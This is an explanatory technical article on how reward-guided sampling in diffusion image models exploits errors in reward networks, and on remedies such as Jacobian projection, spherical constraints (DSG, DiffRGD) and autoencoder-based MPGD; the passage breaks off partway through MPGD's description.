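# Manifold-preserving guidance and robust-classifier gradients against reward hacking in diffusion models

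## How guidance exploits a reward, and what it means to stay near real data

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. By default, it produces images that resemble its training data. Users often want something more specific, such as a particular species of bird, a closer match to a text prompt, or a picture that people would like better. If a second network can score an image for the desired property, that score can serve as a reward. The gradient of the reward gives the change to each pixel that would raise the reward fastest. Adding this gradient at every step, a technique called guidance, steers the diffusion model without changing its weights.

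Every reward network makes errors, and following its gradient moves samples towards them. Strong guidance often produces an image that scores very well but has visible artifacts, or one that looks clean and plausible but lacks the quality the score was meant to measure. Researchers call both outcomes reward hacking. Some remedies try to keep guided samples close to real images, while others try to make the reward's gradient harder to exploit.

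### From noise to image

Training starts from real images and damages them. If $x_0$ is a clean image and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, the noisy version at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sigma_t\,\epsilon, \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{1-\alpha_t},$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ rises, so that at the last step almost nothing of the image remains. The network, written $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, learns to predict the noise in $x_t$. Subtracting the predicted noise and undoing the scaling gives the model's current guess at the finished picture, the clean-image estimate:

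$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}.$$

To generate an image, the sampler runs the process backwards. It starts with pure noise, computes the clean-image estimate, mixes it with slightly less noise than before, and repeats, typically for fifty to a hundred steps. In DDIM, a widely used deterministic sampler, one step is $x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$. Other samplers also add fresh noise at each step.

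The clean-image estimate is an average, as Lu (2026) proves in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*. The density of noisy images is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each scaled-down clean image. The gradient of the logarithm of that sum points from $x_t$ towards the centres of the bumps, each weighted by the probability that its image produced $x_t$. A perfectly trained network therefore yields the mean of all the clean images that could have produced $x_t$, weighted by those probabilities, a result known as Tweedie's formula. When the noise is light, only a few very similar images could have produced $x_t$ and the mean is sharp, but when it is heavy, thousands of different images could have, and their mean is a blur that resembles none of them.

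### Adding the reward

Guidance adds one term to the ordinary step. With $r$ for the reward and $\rho$ for the guidance strength,

$$x_{t-1} = \underbrace{\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}_{\text{ordinary step}} \;+\; \rho\,\nabla_{x_t}\, r\big(\hat{x}_0(x_t)\big).$$

The reward network takes the clean-image estimate as input, but guidance uses the gradient with respect to the noisy image, so the gradient has to be backpropagated through the reward network and then through the diffusion model. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the same update with a loss instead of a reward and a minus sign instead of a plus. This method, called training-free guidance, can use any differentiable network already trained on clean images. Classifier guidance, the older method, requires training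 a new classifier on noisy images for every new goal.

The aim of all this is a particular distribution. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of images that the model produces unguided, the target is

$$p^*(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\,e^{\beta r(x)}.$$

The target distribution multiplies each image's original probability by the exponential of $\beta$ times its reward. With $\beta = 0$ nothing changes, and with $\beta = 1$ one extra point of reward makes an image about 2.7 times as likely relative to the rest. Lu shows that this target maximises the average reward minus $1/\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. It therefore trades some reward for staying close to the original model. *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) points out that maximising the reward alone would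 collapse generation onto the few images with the highest scores and discard what the pretrained model has learned.

The formula also keeps the target from containing any image that the original model could not have produced, since the product is zero wherever $p(x)$ is zero, whatever the reward. This protection is weaker in practice because a learned model gives tiny but nonzero probability to many strange images, and a large $\beta$ can inflate their probability if the reward is wrong enough. The formula does not protect against realistic images whose reward is too high.

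Practical guidance does not sample this target exactly. The exact correction is the gradient of $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r(x_0)} \mid x_t]$, where the expectation averages the exponential of the reward over every clean image compatible with the current noisy image. The update above instead evaluates the reward at the average of those clean images, which is easier but generally gives a different answer. Exact sampling is not a general alternative, since *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (2026) proves that it is computationally intractable even for some rewards that depend on the square of a single linear measurement of the image.

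The shortcut pushes samples too far toward high reward and leaves them too little variety. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, solved a case in closed form, with normally distributed data of variance $v$ and a reward that falls with the squared distance from a chosen point. They scored one randomly sampled completion of the noisy image, which in this case gives on average the same push as scoring the clean-image estimate. When $\beta v = 1$, the correct target moves the mean two thirds of the way to the chosen point and keeps a third of the variance. Their formulas for practical guidance put the mean about 8% past the point and leave less than 14% of the variance. Averaging over $k$ completions helps very slowly, since it shifts the result by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\log k}$. This reward involves no neural network, so it has no hidden errors to exploit, yet the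 samples still cluster too tightly near the optimum. Some problems that appear to come from a bad reward are therefore caused by errors in the guidance calculation.

Many diffusion models do all of this in a compressed space. An autoencoder has an encoder network that shrinks an image to a smaller array, called the latent, and a decoder network that turns the latent back into pixels. A latent diffusion model adds and removes noise on latents, which takes much less computation, and decodes only the finished result. Two of the models tested in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reduce a 256×256 image to a 32×32 grid this way. But most rewards take pixels as input, so guidance has to decode the clean estimate at every step and carry the gradient back through the decoder. This adds computation and puts another imperfect network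 between the reward and the sample.

### The data manifold

A 256×256 colour image is a list of 196,608 numbers, and almost every such list looks like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Its dimension is the number of independent ways an image can vary and still look real. For ImageNet, a large standard benchmark of labelled photographs, Lee and Lee cite estimates of roughly 26 to 43.

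At any point on the manifold, the directions that run along it are called tangent directions. Moving in a tangent direction might turn the bird's head, warm the light, or shift the branch to the left. The remaining directions, called normal directions, lead away from the manifold and change the pixels in ways that photographs never vary, such as adding a fine speckle across the whole frame. By the estimates above, there are several thousand normal directions for every tangent direction.

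In *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) state a theorem that if an update has any component normal to the manifold, every sufficiently small step along it takes the sample off the manifold. The theorem concerns updates to a model's weights, but the geometry is the same for a direct push on an image. A tangent push is safer, but a long straight step along a tangent also ends up off the manifold because the manifold curves.

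The ordinary denoising step counters such drift by pulling the sample back towards the manifold. Lee and Lee note that this pull is weak at high noise and becomes dominant only near the end. But guidance has to act in the early, noisy steps to be effective, because those steps fix the overall content of the picture.

Nobody can specify the manifold of photographs exactly, so every method for staying on it uses an approximation. Han and colleagues use the set of images that the pretrained model can generate. Other methods use the range of an autoencoder or the local behaviour of the denoiser. Each method's effectiveness is limited by how well its approximation matches the real manifold.

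### Why the gradient misleads

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that causes a disproportionate change in a network's output. Shifting each pixel by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to see, can change a classifier's confident prediction of "goldfinch" to an equally confident "toaster". To make an adversarial example, an attacker follows the gradient of the classifier's output with respect to the pixels, and classifier guidance works in much the same way.

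Such changes may exist because training fixes a network's output on real images and, loosely, along the directions in which real images vary. It barely constrains the output along the thousands of directions normal to the manifold, because the training data never varied along them. The slope of the score in those directions is largely an accident of training and may be steep. A gradient computed over all 196,608 numbers mixes the few meaningful slopes with the many accidental ones. Training-free guidance makes this worse in the early steps, when the reward network's input is a blurred average of a kind absent from its training data.

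Shen and colleagues compared classifiers by starting from a random background and taking 1,000 gradient steps towards a class such as "goldfinch", without a diffusion model. The accumulated gradient showed nothing recognisable for a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, trained on clean photographs. With a classifier trained on noisy images, it resembled the target bird. They also tested an adversarially robust classifier, which is trained on images perturbed to fool it. The gradients of robust classifiers tend to show features that a person would associate with the class, and one family of remedies starts from these perceptually aligned gradients.

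They also prove a result that helps explain why noise helps. If a loss never exceeds $C$, its average over Gaussian noise of size $\sigma_t$ has a slope of at most $C\sqrt{2/(\pi\sigma_t^2)}$, however jagged the original loss was. A classifier trained on noisy images learns something close to this smoothed function. A network trained only on clean images has no such guarantee, and guiding with it can produce an image that plainly fails despite its low loss.

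### Two kinds of reward hacking

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as optimising an imperfect proxy at the expense of the true objective. This definition covers two failures that need different remedies.

In off-manifold reward hacking, a sample leaves the region of real images and scores highly because of artifacts. In *Spectral Evolution Search*, Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) describe such samples as typically full of high-frequency noise that is meaningless to a human viewer, and treat them as adversarial examples against the reward model. In principle, a constraint that kept samples near real images would prevent this kind of hacking.

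In on-manifold reward hacking, the image stays realistic but doesn't satisfy the intention behind the reward. Dandapanthula and Boffi guided FLUX.1, a large text-to-image model, with a reward for brightness inside a circle at the top right and darkness elsewhere. The prompt asked for a welder, and guidance brightened the circle by removing the welder. When they reduced the guidance strength according to a schedule derived from their Gaussian analysis, the welder stayed and the reward was still high, so overshoot was at least part of the cause. The evidence is a handful of sample images, without counts. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an older case, in which a vision-language model judged whether a picture showed the requested number of animals. The diffusion model learned to write the number into the image, and one result had "sixx ttutttas" written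 above eight turtles. Pictures with writing in them are ordinary, so keeping samples near real data would not have prevented this.

The distinction is not always clear. Hong and colleagues found structural artifacts with every reward they trained on, including duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head. Each patch of such an image may look photographic even though the whole could not exist. The researchers also tested eight existing reward models on 202 pairs of images, each with one clean image and one with artifacts. Counting ties as half, the models scored the clean image higher between 39% and 68% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The popular preference model HPS scored 53%. Optimising such rewards by any method therefore does almost nothing to discourage structural artifacts.

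A guided sample can also miss its target and get a low score. Lee and Lee call this a graceful failure if the image remains realistic. The user can see the failure in the score and try again.

### Measuring reward and realism separately

Researchers cannot evaluate samples with the same score that guided them, because guidance raises that score by construction, whether it improves the samples or exploits the reward. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the usual pattern, in which the optimised score, HPS v2.1, rises while other rewards and the visible quality of the images fall. Researchers therefore use a held-out evaluator, which is a classifier or reward model that was not used in the guidance.

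Two scores can be only partly independent of each other. When Hong and colleagues trained a generator on HPS, a separate aesthetic score also rose, but the generator depicted objects and their arrangement less correctly. Both scores build on CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions, so agreement between them is weak evidence of improvement. Lee and Lee make the same point about pairs of classifiers, which may share the errors that guidance exploits. They surveyed 17 papers on guidance methods and judged at least four to be at high risk of circular evaluation.

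A second group of measures looks at realism or similarity without reference to the guiding score.

| Measure | What it computes | Better | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Distance between the feature statistics of generated and real images, with each set summarised as a Gaussian | Lower | Unreliable on small samples; mixes realism with variety |
| KID | A similar distance from a kernel comparison of the features, with no Gaussian assumption | Lower | Inherits the blind spots of the feature network |
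| Precision | Share of generated images that lie close to real ones in feature space | Higher | A model that repeats one good picture does well |
| Recall | Share of real images that lie close to generated ones | Higher | Insensitive to a minority of ruined samples |
| LPIPS | Distance between the network features of two particular images | Lower, if the images should match | Needs a reference image |
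| CLIP score | Similarity between CLIP's encodings of an image and a text | Higher | Often serves as a reward itself |

For FID the formula is

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

with $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ for the mean and covariance of the features of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) images. It describes a whole set of images and cannot certify any single one. The usual recommendation is 50,000 generated images. Only two of the 17 papers in Lee and Lee's survey followed it, and most used between 1,000 and 2,048, too few for small differences between methods to mean much. KID copes better with small samples, which is why some papers prefer it. The choice of real images matters as well: guidance towards one species moves the samples away from the average of all ImageNet photographs even when it works, a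 problem that Lee and Lee's Child FID addresses by comparing with the target classes.

Several learned models of human preference appear both as rewards and as held-out evaluators. PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between images, ImageReward was also trained on human preferences, and the aesthetic score predicts visual appeal without using the prompt. Han and colleagues observe that drift off the manifold is easy to spot under a narrow reward, such as one that measures only whether the text in an image is correct. Under PickScore, which rates the whole picture, the images stay attractive enough that drift can raise the score without being noticed.

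### Evidence from fine-tuning

Several of these findings come from reward fine-tuning, which changes the generator's weights until its images score higher. Guidance leaves the weights unchanged and steers one sample at a time. Fine-tuning can apply thousands of updates toward the same reward and erode what the model has learned about how images look, whereas in guidance the frozen model keeps pulling each sample back. The speed and severity of hacking in a fine-tuning experiment are therefore weak evidence about guidance. Hong and colleagues' results are even further removed because their generator, Janus-Pro, produces images token by token instead of by diffusion.

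Findings about the reward model itself also apply to guidance. If HPS cannot distinguish a sound tennis racket from a warped one, it still cannot when it supplies the gradient for guidance. Guidance may even be more vulnerable to reward hacking in one respect, because it uses the reward's gradient, while many fine-tuning methods use reinforcement learning and use only its value. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that direct access to the gradient makes hacking easier.

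Evidence from fine-tuning also suggests that staying close to the original model may not prevent reward hacking. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) describes training on a single reward, GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects are present and correctly arranged. The model learned to produce simplified compositions with missing backgrounds. Adding a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model mostly slowed the hacking, and runs with and without the penalty showed similar hacking at comparable reward. The reweighted target of guidance contains the same penalty, weighted by $\beta$.

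## Projecting the gradient onto the manifold's tangent space, from inverse problems to rewards

If the harmful part of a reward gradient is normal to the manifold, one remedy is to remove that part before using the gradient. This requires an estimate of the tangent directions, which a trained denoiser provides. Researchers first used this estimate for inverse problems, which involve recovering an image from a blurred, noisy or partial measurement.

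### The denoiser's Jacobian as a projection

Chung, Sim and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems using Manifold Constraints*, write the measurement as $y = Hx + \text{noise}$, where the matrix $H$ blurs the image or drops some of its pixels. Earlier solvers alternated an ordinary denoising step with a step that forced the image to agree with $y$. In inpainting, which means filling in a missing region, this often left visible seams. The Manifold Constrained Gradient adds the gradient of the squared mismatch, computed on the clean-image estimate:

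$$x_{t-1} = \text{ordinary step} \;-\; \rho\,\nabla_{x_t}\big\lVert y - H\hat{x}_0(x_t)\big\rVert^2.$$

A final correction then overwrites the sample with the known measurements. Diffusion Posterior Sampling (DPS), a later and widely used method, takes the same gradient step but omits this correction, as *Geophysical inverse problems with measurement-guided diffusion models* (2025) explains. Replacing the negative mismatch with a reward gives the guidance update of the previous section, so ordinary training-free guidance already has whatever protection this gradient offers.

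The mismatch depends on $\hat{x}_0$, but the update moves $x_t$. The chain rule links the two. For any score $r$,

$$\nabla_{x_t}\, r\big(\hat{x}_0(x_t)\big) = J_t^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0} r(\hat{x}_0), \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial \hat{x}_0}{\partial x_t}.$$

The matrix $J_t$ is the denoiser's Jacobian. Each entry gives the change in one pixel of the clean-image estimate per unit change in one pixel of the noisy image. If we add a faint speckle to the noisy image, a good denoiser removes it with the rest of the noise, so the clean-image estimate and the reward stay the same. The gradient therefore has no component along the speckle, even if the reward network reacts strongly to speckle.

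Tweedie's formula makes this precise. Moving $x_t$ slightly in some direction raises the weights of the candidate clean images that lie further in that direction, and differentiating their weighted average gives

$$J_t = \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{\sigma_t^2}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0 \mid x_t),$$

which is the covariance of the candidates up to a scale factor. If all the candidates lie on one flat sheet, they do not differ from each other in any normal direction, and their covariance there is zero. Multiplying the gradient by $J_t$ then deletes its normal part.

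Under the stronger assumption that the manifold is locally flat and the data are spread evenly over it, Chung and colleagues prove that the denoiser maps each noisy image to the nearest point on the manifold. The Jacobian is then an orthogonal projection, apart from a factor of $1/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ that the guidance strength can absorb, so it leaves the tangent part of the gradient undistorted. If the data are uneven, the covariance formula implies that the Jacobian also shrinks the gradient along tangent directions in which images vary little.

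In a test on faces with a missing square, the full method reached an LPIPS distance of 0.089 from the original photographs. Removing the overwriting raised the distance to 0.124, and also measuring the mismatch on the noisy image instead of the clean-image estimate raised it to 0.271. The second increase supports computing the loss on the clean-image estimate, but it does not isolate the effect of the projection, because both versions differentiate through the network. Backpropagation roughly doubled the running time, from 38.7 seconds for an earlier solver with the same number of network evaluations to 81.6 seconds.

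### An example in two dimensions

Let the real images be the points on the horizontal axis of a plane. The tangent direction is then $(1, 0)$ and the normal direction is $(0, 1)$. Suppose the reward's gradient is $(1, 5)$, so the reward rises five times as steeply off the manifold as along it.

A step of 0.1 times this gradient moves the sample by $(0.1, 0.5)$. To first order, the reward rises by the dot product of the gradient and the movement, $1 \times 0.1 + 5 \times 0.5 = 2.6$. The projected step, $(0.1, 0)$, raises the reward by 0.1, so about 96% of the apparent gain comes from leaving the manifold.

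The normal slope is five times as steep but contributes 25 times as much to the reward, because a steeper slope both lengthens the step and increases the reward gained per unit of movement. Someone who looked only at the reward would judge the projected method far worse. Guidance 26 times as strong would recover the gain of 2.6 along the axis, if the reward kept rising at the same rate and the manifold did not curve away over such a long step.

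### The subspace theorem

*Gradient Guidance for Diffusion Models* (Guo, Yuan et al., 2024) drops the requirement that the data spread evenly. It assumes that every image has the form $x = Au$, where $u$ is a list of $d$ numbers and the matrix $A$ turns it into $D$ pixel values, with $d$ much smaller than $D$. The columns of $A$ are perpendicular and have length one. All images then lie in a flat $d$-dimensional subspace, within which they can follow any distribution that has a density.

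Naive guidance adds the reward's gradient at the noisy image, $b_t \nabla r(x_t)$, without passing it through the denoiser. To show how this fails, Guo and colleagues use the reward $r(x) = g^{\top}x$ with $g$ perpendicular to the subspace. Every real image then has the same reward, so guidance can raise the reward only by moving samples off the subspace. For one noise schedule, they prove that if the strength $b_t$ stays above some $b_0$, the average output is displaced from the subspace by more than $e^{-5/2}b_0 \approx 0.08\,b_0$ times $g$. The denoiser pulls the sample back toward the subspace at each step, but the gradient pushes it out again.

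Their alternative, look-ahead guidance, follows the gradient of $(y - g^{\top}\hat{x}_0(x_t))^2$ downhill, where $y$ is a target value for the reward. Noise outside the subspace carries no information about $u$, so an exact denoiser ignores it. The clean-image estimate therefore has the form

$$\hat{x}_0(x_t) = A\,m_t(A^{\top}x_t)$$

for some function $m_t$. If $M_t$ is the derivative of $m_t$, the Jacobian is $A M_t A^{\top}$ and its transpose is $A M_t^{\top} A^{\top}$. Whatever vector this transpose multiplies, the result is $A$ times something and so lies in the subspace. For the perpendicular reward, $A^{\top}g = 0$ and the guidance vanishes, as it should.

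The theorem assumes a linear reward. For other rewards, the algorithm works in rounds. It generates a batch of samples, takes the reward's gradient at their average, and uses that fixed vector to guide the next batch. With a concave reward and a linear denoiser, which amounts to treating the data as Gaussian, the average output converges to the point in the subspace that maximises

$$r(x) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu),$$

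where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training data. The penalty grows fastest in the directions in which training images vary least. The proof also needs $\lambda$ to exceed a minimum that depends on how quickly the reward's gradient changes, so this form of guidance generally stops short of the highest reward in the subspace. Guo and colleagues can reach that maximum by repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own samples, but in their simulations this increased the off-subspace error.

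### Curved manifolds and imperfect denoisers

Later work has applied the conclusion to real images. *An Empirical Study of Sampling Hyperparameters in Diffusion-Based Super-Resolution* (2025), for example, describes the Manifold Constrained Gradient as keeping the correction from pushing the sample off the manifold. Even an exact denoiser cannot guarantee this on a curved manifold.

Now suppose the real images form a circle of radius 1, and the candidates for a noisy image cluster around its top, with normally distributed angles of standard deviation $s$ radians. Because the circle curves down on both sides, the candidates vary vertically as well as horizontally. The ratio of their vertical to horizontal variance is $\tanh(s^2/2)$. Under light noise, with $s = 0.1$, this ratio is 0.005, and multiplying the gradient $(1, 5)$ by the Jacobian leaves a normal component only 2.5% as large as the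 tangent one. Under heavy noise, with $s = 1$, the ratio is 0.46 and the normal component is 2.3 times as large as the tangent one. The projection is therefore weakest in the early, noisiest steps, when guidance matters most.

A trained denoiser also makes errors, and even small ones matter because there are so many normal directions. The upper estimate for ImageNet is about 43 tangent directions out of 196,608. If the reward is equally steep in every direction and the Jacobian lets through 1% of each normal component, about 98% of the first-order gain still comes from off-manifold movement. Training does little to control this error because it fits the denoiser's output, not its derivative. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising as Projection*, note that accurate outputs do not generally imply an accurate Jacobian.

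Chung and colleagues reply to this objection that the denoiser's errors are concentrated at heavy noise, where the gradient of the mismatch is small. The reply is less convincing for rewards, because a reward network may be highly sensitive to the blurred images it receives in those steps. It also fails for any method that rescales the gradient to a fixed length. Chung and colleagues also note that the denoiser trains only on images with the right amount of noise, so its predictions may become unreliable once guidance has moved a sample away from such images.

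### Keeping the right amount of noise

In high dimensions, the length of the added noise is nearly constant, so the noisy images at a given step lie close to a thin shell around the scaled data manifold. Some papers call a sample off-manifold when it leaves this shell, which is a different failure from ending up with an unrealistic image.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion*, build their method, DSG, on this geometry. A sampler that adds fresh noise draws the next image from a Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and some standard deviation $s_t$ for every pixel value. With $n$ pixel values, nearly every draw lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{n}\,s_t$ from the mean. For a 256×256 colour image this is $443\,s_t$, give or take $0.7\,s_t$. DSG replaces the random draw with the point on that sphere that lies furthest along the gradient:

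$$x_{t-1} = \mu_t + \sqrt{n}\,s_t\,\frac{\nabla_{x_t} r}{\lVert \nabla_{x_t} r\rVert}.$$

The formula adds almost no computation. Because the gradient sets only the direction, a steep reward cannot make the step too long. But the method needs a sampler that adds noise, since in deterministic DDIM $s_t$ is zero and the sphere shrinks to a point.

A point on the sphere can be an atypical draw. Random noise has a component of about $s_t$ along any fixed direction, whereas the full DSG step has a component of $443\,s_t$ along the gradient. The sphere rules out movement only along the radius, which is one direction in 196,608, so the Jacobian still has to remove the other adversarial directions. Yang and colleagues soften the step by mixing the gradient direction with random noise and rescaling the result to the sphere, but they acknowledge that the method still reduces the variety of the samples.

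Their theoretical explanation is less persuasive than the method. They attribute the deviation to the error from scoring an average image, and prove that this error grows with the number of dimensions if the loss is strongly convex. But the proof bounds the error in the loss, not in its gradient. With a squared-error loss and a fixed spread of candidates, the error is constant, so its gradient is zero and it does not move the sample.

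In tests on 1,000 face images with noisy measurements, adding DSG to DPS lowered FID from 21.2 to 15.8 for inpainting and from 44.1 to 28.2 for deblurring. The advantage grew when the sampler took fewer steps. Going from 100 steps to 20 lowered DPS's inpainting PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel accuracy measure where higher is better, from 27.7 to 12.1 decibels. With DSG it fell only from 31.0 to 27.5. The original Manifold Constrained Gradient did badly in the same comparison, with an FID of 144.5 for upscaling against 39.4 for DPS. The two methods share a gradient step, so the likely cause is the overwriting, which copies measurement noise into the image.

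Liao, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *DiffRGD* that DSG's fixed sphere does not preserve the Gaussian distribution of the noise. DiffRGD first draws the next image at random, as an unguided sampler would, and holds its distance from the mean fixed. It then removes the part of the gradient that points along the radius, takes a step, and rescales the result back to the sphere. This is Riemannian gradient descent, or gradient descent confined to a curved surface, though the surface here is the noise sphere rather than the data manifold. DiffRGD makes three of these updates per denoising step, and each needs a new gradient through the denoiser.

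On 150 face images, DiffRGD reached an FID of 21.9 for inpainting, against 36.3 for DSG and 42.7 for DPS. FID is unreliable with so few images, but DiffRGD also did better on pixel accuracy and LPIPS. For motion blur, DiffRGD was less accurate, at 25.8 decibels, than DSG at 26.8 and ADMMDiff, another constrained method, at 27.3.

### Other ways to find the tangent directions

Some methods take their estimate of the tangent directions from an autoencoder. DiffStateGrad, which Zirvi, Tolooshams and Anandkumar (2024) introduced in *Diffusion State-Guided Projected Gradient for Inverse Problems*, takes it from the image under construction. It treats the noisy image or latent as a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which breaks the matrix into simple row-and-column patterns ordered by strength. The method keeps the $r$ strongest patterns, enough to account for a chosen share of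 the total, and projects the gradient matrix $G$ onto them:

$$G' = U_r U_r^{\top}\, G\, V_r V_r^{\top},$$

where the columns of $U_r$ and $V_r$ hold the patterns. A fine speckle spreads over all the patterns, so this should remove much of it, while a broad distortion that follows the main shapes of the picture can survive. In the early steps the image is mostly noise, its patterns have similar strengths, and the projection removes little.

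Zirvi and colleagues tested whether the choice of patterns matters. When they added their projection to an existing solver for filling in randomly missing pixels, LPIPS fell from 0.246 to 0.165, whereas projecting onto a random subspace raised it to 0.299. Their method also reduced the rate of outright failure from 26% to 4% in phase retrieval, which reconstructs an image from the magnitudes of its Fourier transform. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that no theorem guarantees that the selected subspace matches the manifold's tangent space.

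Zhang and colleagues themselves avoid the Jacobian by taking the gradient step first and denoising afterwards. In a convention that adds noise without shrinking the image, their update is

$$x_{t-1} = (1-w_t)\,x_t + w_t\,\hat{x}_0\big(x_t + \eta\,\nabla r(x_t)\big), \qquad w_t = 1 - \frac{\sigma_{t-1}}{\sigma_t},$$

with $\eta$ for the guidance strength. In the two-dimensional example, the gradient moves the sample by $(0.1, 0.5)$, and a denoiser that projects exactly returns it to the axis at $(0.1, 0)$. The theory also covers curved manifolds. Close to a smooth manifold, an exact denoiser differs from the nearest-point projection by at most a constant times $\sigma|\log\sigma|$, and a trained denoiser adds its own error to that bound. The guarantee starts only when the noise is low and the sample is already near the manifold, so it does not cover the early steps.

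One of their experiments measures how much of an apparent gain is real. A diffusion model generates a path for a wheeled robot and the controls meant to produce it, while guidance pulls the path towards a target circle. Running the controls through the true equations of motion gives the path the robot would actually take. Naive guidance cut the average planned cost from 1.38 to 0.02 but the executed cost only from 1.49 to 1.17, so about three quarters of the improvement existed only in the plan. Denoising after the gradient step cut the planned cost to 0.06 and the executed cost to 0.22, so nearly all of the improvement was real. A competing method that uses the Jacobian did slightly better on the circle, at 0.18, but worse on two other paths.

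This update takes the gradient at the noisy image. That would be a problem for image rewards, because a reward network trained on clean images would have to score very noisy ones. Taking the gradient there is harmless when the objective is a simple formula for the distance between paths.

*Manifold-Optimal Guidance* (2026) also makes a geometric correction, but tests it on classifier-free guidance rather than on rewards. Classifier-free guidance steers with the difference between a model's predictions with and without the prompt.

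### From measurement losses to learned rewards

Most of these results come from inverse problems, where the loss is hard to exploit. The mismatch $\lVert y - Hx\rVert^2$ is a fixed formula, and the true image comes close to minimising it. A restored image can fit the measurement and still be wrong in the missing region, but it cannot do so by exploiting an error in $H$ when $H$ is known exactly. A learned reward is a trained network, so it has spurious gradients and may have no natural maximum. Success at deblurring is therefore evidence that a constraint limits the damage from large steps, but only weak evidence that it would stop an adversarial gradient.

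DSG and DiffRGD were also tested with losses from trained networks. Each loss compares the network's features for the sample with its features for a reference, such as a photograph of the person whose face the sample should show. FreeDoM, which appears in the table, is a training-free guidance method similar to DPS. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the baseline first.

| Method | Guiding network | Baseline | Match to the reference | KID |
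|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | ArcFace (face recognition) | FreeDoM | Distance 0.545 to 0.371 | 0.0165 to 0.0092 |
| DiffRGD | ArcFace (face recognition) | DSG | Distance 0.340 to 0.303 | 0.014 to 0.011 |
| DiffRGD | BiSeNet (face segmentation) | DSG | Overlap 0.750 to 0.804 | 0.028 to 0.026 |
| DiffRGD | AODA (sketch extraction) | DSG | Distance 21.36 to 19.48 | 0.024 to 0.012 |

Match and realism improved together in every row, which exploitation would not produce. However, the match scores appear to come from the guiding networks, which leaves KID as the only independent evidence. These losses are also easier to optimise safely than an open-ended score, because a real photograph can reach the minimum.

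Liao and colleagues then varied the guidance strength for segmentation on 100 images. Increasing DSG's strength raised the overlap with the requested layout from 0.53 to 0.93 but worsened FID from 96 to 249. The samples that best matched the layout were thus the least realistic, even though every step stayed on the sphere. For DiffRGD, overlap rose from 0.74 to 0.86 and FID from 81 to 108. At an overlap of about 0.75, DiffRGD had an FID of 81 and DSG one of 110, so DiffRGD's advantage does not come only from weaker guidance. But DiffRGD never reached the overlap of 0.90 that DSG achieved at an FID of 158, so the realism of its images at that level is untested.

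Two other experiments used learned scores without a reference. Zhang and colleagues guided simulated robots towards plans with a high predicted return, then measured the return the robots actually earned. Denoising after the gradient step raised the actual return from 93.0 to 94.8 for a hopping robot and from 76.7 to 78.1 for a walking one, and made almost no difference for a third. These gains are small, but they were measured independently of the guiding score.

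Guo and colleagues applied look-ahead guidance to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model. Their reward was an ImageNet classifier with its last layer replaced by random weights, so a high score had no intended meaning. As the reward rose, the images lost their detailed backgrounds and changed from photographs to abstract, stylised pictures. Because the reward was arbitrary, the experiment cannot show whether guidance would exploit a meaningful one. The change of style also does not prove that the samples left the model's manifold, since Stable Diffusion learned from drawings and paintings as well as photographs.

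## Projecting the update through an autoencoder: Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion

Finding tangent directions with the denoiser's Jacobian takes a lot of computation, because every guidance step has to backpropagate through the diffusion model, usually the largest network involved. *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion* (He, Murata et al., 2024) avoids this by taking the tangent directions from an autoencoder. The method, MPGD, combines an existing diffusion model and autoencoder with any differentiable reward, and requires no training.

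### The shortcut

Ordinary training-free guidance scores the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$ but applies the gradient to the noisy image $x_t$. MPGD edits the estimate itself and then adds the noise back. One step has three parts:

1. Run the diffusion model on $x_t$ to get the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ and the clean-image estimate $\hat{x}_0$.
2. Move the estimate towards higher reward: $\hat{x}_0' = \hat{x}_0 + \rho\,\nabla_{\hat{x}_0} r(\hat{x}_0)$.
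3. Restore the noise at the next, lower level: $x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0' + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$.

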